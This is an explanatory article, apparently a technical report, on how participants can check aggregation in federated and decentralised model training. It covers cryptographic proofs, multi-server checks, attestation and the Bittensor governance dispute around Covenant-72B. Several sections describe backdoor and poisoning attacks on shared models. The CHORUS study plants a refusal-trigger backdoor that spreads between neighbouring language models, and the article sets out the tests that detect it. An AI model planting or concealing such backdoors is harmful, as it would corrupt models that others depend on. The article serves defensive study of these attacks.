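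Square roots and divisions are awkward to prove, so the server proves an equivalent statement that avoids them. If $\bar w$ is the reference, $w_i$ the scaled update and $T$ the threshold, an update passes when

$$(\bar w \cdot w_i)^2 \ge T^2 \,\lVert \bar w \rVert^2 \,\lVert w_i \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar w \cdot w_i \ge 0 .$$

In the example, the right-hand side of the first condition is $0.903^2 \times 10 \times 1$, or about 8.15. The first three hospitals pass, since $3^2 = 9$, and the fourth fails, since $1^2 = 1$.

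Anyone who can read the bulletin board can check the proofs. The verifier compiles its own list of submissions from all validly signed entries that arrived before the deadline, so a server that ignored one would fail the check. The server also publishes a commitment to the result, which lets participants confirm that the model they received is the one in the proof.

An outside auditor could check every round in this way, which would help participants who join late. Someone who enters in round 500 otherwise has to trust the previous 499 rounds. EIFL offers no record for such an audit, because only the participants in a round take part in its check.

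The proofs hide which updates the server rejected and how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how to stay just above the threshold. But if an honest hospital has unusual patients, the filter could exclude its updates in every round without the hospital knowing, because it would see only valid proofs.

A larger drawback is the loss of privacy from the server, which sees every update in full. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave out secure aggregation. They also assume that the server does not help a participant submit an incorrectly scaled update. An optional proof from each participant removes this assumption, but checking these proofs takes longer than checking the rest of the protocol.

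The filter works fairly well given its restrictions. Across three datasets and six attacks, with attackers making up 10% to 40% of participants, accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of an unattacked model. The loss was 2.8 points with the median and 1.8 with the same team's earlier filter, but the earlier filter's calculations are impractical to prove. The attacks were mostly meant to make the model worse overall, and the tests did not measure whether a backdoor could get through.

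With 100 participants and a million weights, each round's proofs take an estimated two and a half minutes to produce and one and a half to check. With 1,000 participants, they take 30 minutes and 14 minutes. At roughly 30 bytes each, a million commitments come to 30 megabytes per participant per round, compared with four megabytes for an ordinary update at four bytes per weight. Hospitals that train a small model over several days could probably accept the extra time and data, but a language model like Covenant-72B has 72,000 times as many weights.

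### Servers that check each other

*PRoVeFL* divides the work among two or more servers and requires at least one of them to be honest. Participants encrypt their updates with a joint key, so all the servers must cooperate to decrypt anything. This combination lets the servers filter updates without reading them.

To find the extreme values that a trimmed mean discards, for example, the servers need to know only which of two values is larger. They compute the difference in encrypted form, multiply it by a secret random number $r$, and decrypt the result together. If the two values are 5 and 3 and $r$ is 17, they see 34. The positive sign shows that the first value is larger, but the servers can't tell by how much because none of them knows $r$.

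Each participant also publishes a commitment to every weight, $h_i = g^{u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the weight. The servers set up the public number $g$ as $g_0^{\,r}$. When one server reports a difference $d$ between participants $i$ and $j$, another server can check that

$$\frac{h_i}{h_j} = g_0^{\,d} .$$

The two sides match only if $d$ equals $r(u_i - u_j)$, so a false difference would fail the check. The honest server then withholds its part of the decryption, and the round stops. A dishonest server could stop training in the same way.

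Participants do not have to check any proofs, but they must trust that at least one server is honest, though they need not know which. If all the servers send the same model, the honest server has sent it too. If the models differ, participants know that something is wrong but not which server to believe. The assumption is most plausible if rival institutions run the servers, and much less plausible if all the servers belong to one cloud account.

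The amount of data sent depends heavily on the filter. With two servers, 200 participants and 100,000 weights, Krum, which compares every pair of updates, required 26 gigabytes, and the trimmed mean required 5.9. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the servers compute from a small trusted dataset, required about 0.5.

### A temporary marker as evidence of inclusion

Qin and colleagues test the model's behaviour instead of using cryptographic proofs. In each round, one participant secretly acts as the checker. Its update includes a temporary marker, a harmless backdoor that only the checker knows how to trigger. If the new shared model responds to the trigger, the server probably included the checker's update. Later training erases the marker because nobody reinforces it.

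The server doesn't know whose turn it is to check, and secure aggregation prevents it from inspecting individual updates for a marker. In tests on three image datasets, the marker worked on more than 70% of the checker's test images when the server behaved honestly, but on only about 10%, roughly chance level for a ten-class task, when the server left out the checker's update.

If the server leaves out a share $\rho$ of participants in each of $k$ rounds, and the checker is a fresh random choice each time, the chance of detecting it is

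$$1 - (1 - \rho)^k .$$

The chance of detecting a server that leaves out 10% of participants is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and more than 99.99% after 100. In practice, the scheme uses a secret rota in which everyone takes a turn before anyone has a second. A server that always excluded the same one of ten hospitals should therefore fail a check within ten rounds. A server that excluded a hospital only in the final round would have a 90% chance of escaping notice.

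The marker is good evidence that the server included an update, but it does little to show that the server added nothing else. A server could average every update correctly and then make a small change of its own, and the marker would probably still work. Only the checker can run the test, so the other participants also have to trust the result it reports. A dishonest checker could raise a false alarm or hide a real failure.

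The method also conflicts with defences against poisoning, because a filter that catches backdoors might reject the honest checker's update. After training, each institution privately trains its copy a little further to erase any remaining markers. The final models then differ slightly, so the institutions can no longer compare hashes to confirm that they all have the same model.

### What the schemes require

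The reported times cover different work on different computers and are not directly comparable.

| Scheme | Who checks | Main trust assumption | Participants | Weights | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| EIFL (Liao and colleagues) | Participants in that round | No participant helps the server | 20–100 | 20,000–100,000 | 0.17 s and 7.8 KB per participant at the largest size |
| End-to-end proofs (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | Anyone who can read the board | Reliable board, and one authenticated submission per participant | 100–1,000 (estimated) | 100,000–1 million | 2–30 min to prove, 9 s–14 min to check |
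| *PRoVeFL* | The other servers | At least one honest server | 10–200 | 62,000–818,000 | 0.73 s per participant and 3.5 s per server, for a simple filter with 200 participants and 500,000 weights |
| Temporary markers (Qin and colleagues) | One secret participant per round | The server can't identify the checker, and the checker reports honestly | Not reported | Up to about 11 million | About 1 s for the checker |

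The marker scheme ran on the largest model, though the evidence it provides is the narrowest. A cryptographic scheme that Qin and colleagues used for comparison took 1,934 seconds per round on the same model.

### Attested server code

Google's confidential federated computations, which Eichner and colleagues described in 2024, rely on trusted hardware instead of a mathematical proof for each round. A phone encrypts its contribution and ties it to a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A small program called a ledger runs in a trusted execution environment and releases a decryption key only to a program whose hardware attestation matches the policy.

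Outsiders can build the program from Google's published source code and check that its hash matches the attested one. A public log records which programs the system may use. To make phones accept a malicious program, the operator would have to record it permanently in that log, where researchers could find it. As with logs of patches, the log helps only if somebody examines the entries.

This approach could avoid several of the compromises above. The protected program can read and filter individual updates while the operator can't see them, so robust aggregation no longer conflicts with privacy. The program can use any filter, including ones that are impractical to prove cryptographically, and participants don't have to publish a commitment for every weight. But they have to trust the chip maker and accept the risk of side channels.

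The design mainly protects the privacy of what phones send. An operator who receives a correct result from the protected program could still distribute a different model. To prevent this, the program would have to sign the hash of each new model, and participants' software would have to reject any model without that signature.

### Changes outside the agreed rule

Cryptographic proofs and attestation can show that the server applied the agreed rule to the participants' updates, but whoever writes that rule can still influence the model. Lesaignoux and colleagues' proven guarantee, for instance, covers only the "publicly specified aggregation procedure". In the four-hospital example, lowering the threshold from 0.903 to 0.3 would let the fourth hospital's update through, and the proof would still be valid.

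The proof also does not cover the starting model. If the server supplied initial weights that already contained a backdoor, the backdoor might survive even if every later round were correct. Participants could instead generate the starting weights from a public random number. If they begin with an existing model, they can at least check that everyone has the version its developer published, though that does not rule out a backdoor.

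A patch is a deliberate exception to the rule. If $F$ is the agreed aggregation rule, $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_K$ are the participants' updates and $p$ is the patch, the model that participants receive is

$$w' = F(w, \Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_K) + p .$$

A proof about $F$ does not cover the patch $p$. Software that accepts only proved results would reject the patch, even if the model urgently needed repair. But if the software accepts any file that the server labels as a patch, a dishonest operator can use that label to avoid the proof.

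Each exception therefore needs its own evidence. A patch could require signatures from three of five hospitals on the hash of the corrected model. A deletion could require a proof of unlearning, although such a proof doesn't show that the request was harmless. A rollback needs approval too, because the proof for an old model stays valid after the model is out of date.

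## Who has the last word in decentralised training networks?

A training network doesn't need a server to average its participants' updates. In the run that produced the language model Covenant-72B, participants put compressed updates into cloud storage where the others could read them. Each participant then downloaded the chosen updates and computed the next model on its own machines. Nobody could pass off a false average, because everyone had the same files and could calculate it themselves. But participants didn't decide which updates were included or write the rules for choosing them.

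### How Gauntlet selects updates

The selection system, called Gauntlet, ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for contributing to AI projects. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Anyone could register, with any hardware, so Gauntlet evaluated the updates rather than the people who sent them.

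The validator that does the judging is a participant who has staked tokens, meaning put them up as a deposit. It runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model matches the main one, then tries out some of the updates, one at a time, on small batches of text. If $L(w)$ is the current model's error and $\Delta_i$ is the change that participant $i$ proposes, the score is roughly

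$$s_i = L(w) - L(w + \Delta_i) .$$

An update that lowers the error from 2.50 to 2.48 scores 0.02. Since good scores earn tokens, participants have a reason to copy somebody else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of the data and compares the improvement on that portion with the improvement on other text. Someone who trained on the assigned portion should improve the model most there. If the gain is larger elsewhere, the participant gets a negative score. The batches are small and random, so a rating system like those used for chess players smooths the scores over many rounds.

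Finally, the validator picks up to 20 updates to average for the round. *Covenant-72B* reports that, on average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates and 16.9 had theirs included. The software also rescales the updates relative to their median size, so an abnormally large one can't dominate. With 20 contributors, each has a 5% share of the round.

These scores should expose broken machines and idle participants. They offer less protection against a backdoor, which can leave the error on ordinary text almost unchanged. Other participants can read the submitted updates, so anyone with enough hardware to run a model of this size could in principle repeat the scoring.

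### What the organisers changed during the run

The team behind the run, Covenant AI, adjusted the training several times. Partway through, fewer participants had joined than it expected, so it held one learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. Later, when progress stalled, it lowered a second learning rate, $\alpha$, from 1 to 0.65. This number multiplies the whole average:

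$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \Delta_i ,$$

where $R$ is the number of contributors. With 20 contributors, each one's influence fell from 5% to 3.25%. Near the end the team also switched from general web text to a different mixture, including code, mathematics and instructions. All of these look like sensible engineering decisions, and the lower rate did help. No participant could have made them by sending an update.

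The team also changed the rules for participants. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, explains that the team shortened the time allowed for each round when participants found ways to work faster, and revised the reward system because some participants were falling out of sync with the others.

Participants who joined late depended on a single validator, usually the one with the largest stake, for the saved models they loaded. Validators sometimes ran out of memory during the run, which could also put other participants out of sync. These failures were accidental, but they show how much a network without a central server can still depend on one machine.

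Covenant AI carried out the last stage outside the network, training the finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the chat version. Nobody else's updates diluted those changes. The company also published the model from before this stage, so a user who doesn't trust the chat version can start from the earlier one.

### Psyche's coordinator and witnesses

Psyche, a network from Nous Research, coordinates training through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (here, Solana). The contract keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers used to assign each participant's training data. It also removes a participant when enough others report that it has stopped responding.

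The random numbers also determine which participants serve as witnesses, who report on what the others have done. If too few witnesses report, training stops and the run enters a "cooldown", which also follows each epoch, a block of perhaps 500 training steps. During a cooldown, certain participants upload the model to Hugging Face, a public repository, and send its address to the contract. Newcomers can load that copy or collect the weights layer by layer from participants who already have them. Collecting the weights from participants makes newcomers somewhat less dependent on the uploaders.

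In Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, witnesses are supposed to check that other participants are active and that their work is correct. However, the witnesses' reports use Bloom filters, which are compact records of which results participants have shared. A Bloom filter occasionally counts a missing result as present, and even when it is right, it shows only that a result arrived, not whether it is correct.

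Nous Research proposes checking results by giving the same work to two participants and comparing their answers. Honest answers can differ slightly because computers round numbers, and two identical chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Psyche's compression adds further variation, since each participant's copy of the model is slightly different. The network must therefore accept answers within a range. If the range is too narrow, it will reject honest participants, but if it is too wide, an attacker could push the model a little in every round. The company suggests combining three measures of similarity, because an attacker could fool any one of them, but concedes that "a practical implementation is still an open problem".

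Nous Research's later announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, describes software improvements and a wider range of models, but no solution to this problem. *Covenant-72B* reports that Psyche's first large run admitted only approved participants. Approval makes an attack less likely, but it also gives somebody the power to decide who takes part.

The announcement also promises that smart contracts will coordinate the runs "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the daily work, but people at Nous Research still chose the models and the data and decided when to move on from the first run to other projects. Neither document explains who can pause a run at will, change its settings or upgrade the contract. The upgrade power matters most, because on Solana whoever holds a contract's upgrade key can replace its code, unless they have permanently given up that power. Participants who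 don't know whether such a key exists can't tell how long the current rules will last.

### Why Covenant AI left Bittensor

Bittensor hosts many separate projects, called subnets, each with its own token. The network regularly creates new units of its main token, TAO, and divides them among the subnets in payments called emissions. Covenant AI ran three subnets, including Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. Covenant AI could set the rules inside its subnets, but the payments that attracted participants depended on the network's rules.

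Three people, known as the Triumvirate, hold the keys that approve network upgrades. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. Dare alleged that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and deploys changes "without process and without consensus", as The Block reported. Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI, and Steeves replied to each the next day.

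| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its community channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, which he called "genuine, honest criticism", and later restored the ability |
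| He declared the subnets' infrastructure obsolete without consulting the team | He didn't know what this referred to |
| He used large, visible token sales to apply pressure | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he had a right to sell |

Steeves didn't answer the broader claim that he controlled the Triumvirate, The Block noted.

Both men had money at stake. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to *The Bittensor Schism*, an article in TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor. The price of TAO fell 15% in two hours. Many in the community accused Dare of cashing out at their expense, although some of the harshest critics agreed the governance complaint had some merit. The sale is a reason to be cautious about Dare's motives, but it doesn't change who controlled the keys.

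The dispute concerned authority over the network. Neither side alleged that anyone had poisoned Covenant-72B or tampered with its weights.

### What is established and what is alleged

Bittensor's documentation confirms that a small group can change the network. *Governance* explains that upgrades and other privileged operations go through "sudo", a form of administrator access. The Triumvirate controls this access with three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network. Participants have no vote on the blockchain, and the developers have removed the code for an earlier senate. Before the dispute, Bittensor had already described this in its roadmap as a "centralized model" in which any two of the three keys are enough to act.

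It isn't established that Steeves controlled the group. He gave the Foundation as his affiliation on the Gauntlet paper, which he wrote with Dare and others, and he was still presenting the network's plans in May. This is good evidence of influence, but he would have needed effective control of two keys to act alone. A blockchain can record which keys signed an upgrade, but not whether the second signer reviewed the change or simply followed instructions.

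The disagreement about emissions may be partly about words. If payments to a subnet depend on trading in its token, a large holder can reduce them by selling, without any special access. Steeves could have made what he regarded as an ordinary sale, and Dare could have experienced it as a suspension. Steeves also addressed only his own powers in his reply. Two key holders acting together could presumably have changed how the network divides emissions, since they can approve new code for it. The published accounts contain no proof that they did so to Covenant AI.

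### New rules for subnets, the same keys for the network

The first major change after the dispute dealt with developers who abandon a subnet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* presents it as the network's response to Covenant AI's exit ("Const" is Steeves's nickname). Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes how it has worked since July. People who lock up a subnet's tokens earn "conviction", and whoever builds up enough can take over the subnet once it is a year old. If a challenger locks $m$ tokens, their conviction after $t$ days is about

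$$c(t) = m\left(1 - e^{-t/43}\right),$$

which reaches 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86.

The threshold was at first 10% of the subnet's tokens, counting everyone's conviction together. An upgrade in August changed which tokens counted and accidentally made takeovers cheaper. The next upgrade, which Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* dates to 14 August, raised the threshold to 18% and required the challenger to reach it with a single key. In a subnet with a million eligible tokens, a challenger who locks 200,000 needs a conviction of 180,000, or 90% of the full amount, which takes about 99 days. The owner can see the challenge during that time, and the owner's own locked tokens count immediately. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) examined the 88 subnets old enough for a takeover and found the existing owner ahead in every one.

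These rules make it harder for developers to sell their holdings and still keep a subnet, but they don't address Dare's complaint about the Triumvirate. Within a month, two of the upgrades changed the conditions for owning a subnet, which shows how much power remains at the centre.

Bittensor was already planning to replace sudo before the dispute. An earlier proposal, described in TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, would have ended with a vote to disable sudo. In May, Steeves promised governance on the blockchain by the summer and said that the Foundation would dissolve itself, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*.

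Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would allow a selected group of up to 20 people to propose changes. The three-member Triumvirate would have seven days to consider each proposal, and two members would have to approve it. An approved proposal would go to a second group of up to 32 leading subnet owners and holders of large stakes, who would have between one and two days to object. If at least 75% voted in favour, the change would take effect at once, and if at least 51% voted against, it would fail. Otherwise it would take effect at the end of that period.

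Members who stay silent would therefore count as consenting. If the percentages apply to all 32 members, 17 would have to object within two days to stop a change, and 16 objections would only delay it. The Triumvirate could still block any proposal by letting the seven days pass. Even so, a second group with the power to refuse would be a real check, which the network now lacks.

In August, the plan still warned that the system was not yet in operation and that the second stage would provide no check until the network had filled the seats. Bittensor's *Releases* lists upgrades through October 2026, and none of the summaries announces the end of sudo.

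Since July, an automated process has tested each upgrade and verified that the key holders sign the exact version it built. This prevents anyone from swapping the file at the last moment, but it doesn't limit what the key holders can approve.

### Letting neighbours vote

Participants can also judge each other's updates without a validator. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called CHORUS, in which each participant's neighbours examine and vote on its update.

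In one simulation, 16 organisations jointly adapted a language model, each exchanging updates with three neighbours. One organisation planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. Honest organisations absorbed the backdoor when they averaged in their neighbours' updates, and then passed it on. There was little sign of the attack for about the first 12 of the 24 rounds. By the end, without a defence, the trigger worked up to 78% of the time on the worst-affected honest model.

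CHORUS does not require knowledge of the trigger. In its first test, a neighbour shows the received model an example of a refusal and measures how often the model copies it, since backdoored models copy refusals far more often than clean ones. The neighbour flags the update if the model refuses more than 25% of the test prompts. If most neighbours flag the update, all of them reject it.

The second test looks for a phrase that the model has memorised. The neighbours collect phrases that the received model keeps producing and pool their lists. Each neighbour then measures how much more likely a phrase $y$ becomes after the model has seen it used as an example. A clean model becomes much more likely to repeat the phrase, but a model that has memorised it was already likely to produce it, so the example changes little. If $G_{\text{sent}}(y)$ is the gain for the received model and $G_{\text{own}}(y)$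 the gain for the neighbour's own, the neighbour rejects the update when

$$\frac{G_{\text{sent}}(y)}{G_{\text{own}}(y)} < 0.1 .$$

In one case, the gains for the attacker's refusal were −0.08 and 1.07, a ratio of about −0.07. Each neighbour runs this test itself, so a dishonest neighbour can add phrases to the list but can't change another neighbour's result.

In one of the four combinations of model and dataset, one test alone missed about 10% of the attacker's updates and the other missed about 8%. Used together, the tests missed none in any of the four. The backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from between 48% and 63% to at most 2.2%. Ordinary refusals probably accounted for most of the remaining rate, because rejecting exactly the attacker's updates still left a rate of up to 1.7%. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest updates, whereas a rival method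 rejected more than a third.

Training took about three to four times as long, mainly because each organisation had to generate text for the tests. The extra messages came to only 404 bytes per update, compared with about 80 megabytes for the update itself.

Biswas and colleagues assume that most of each participant's neighbours are honest, which here means at least two of the three. That is plausible among hospitals that know each other, but in an open network one person could register many times and make up most of an honest participant's neighbours. The experiments also tested only refusals, so they are weak evidence about other backdoors, such as one that produces false information.

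Neighbours can test an update this way only if they can run the whole model. Some networks divide a large model among their nodes, and 2026 research on decentralised post-training found that a node holding a whole section can alter that section alone.

### When the rules themselves change

CHORUS gives every neighbour a vote on an update, but somebody else wrote the software that counts the votes. If a new version raised the first test's threshold from 25% to 100%, no score could exceed it, and the vote would never reject anything even if every neighbour ran the test honestly. A new version could also change who counts as a neighbour or remove the vote.

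Participants could also vote on software changes. They would first have to agree on who may vote, how many votes a change needs and what happens if nobody responds, and those rules would need protection as well. Bittensor's planned system would favour large token holders and let changes pass by default. A group of hospitals might prefer to give each hospital one vote and require explicit approval for every change.

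Bittensor participants would find it hard to refuse a change they hadn't approved, because new network rules arrive through the blockchain. For the July upgrade, Arbos told operators they didn't need to install anything. An operator who objected would have had to leave or persuade others to run a separate version of the network.

Covenant AI chose to leave. It could continue its research elsewhere, and the weights of Covenant-72B were already public under an open licence. But it lost access to the emissions that had paid participants to train the model.
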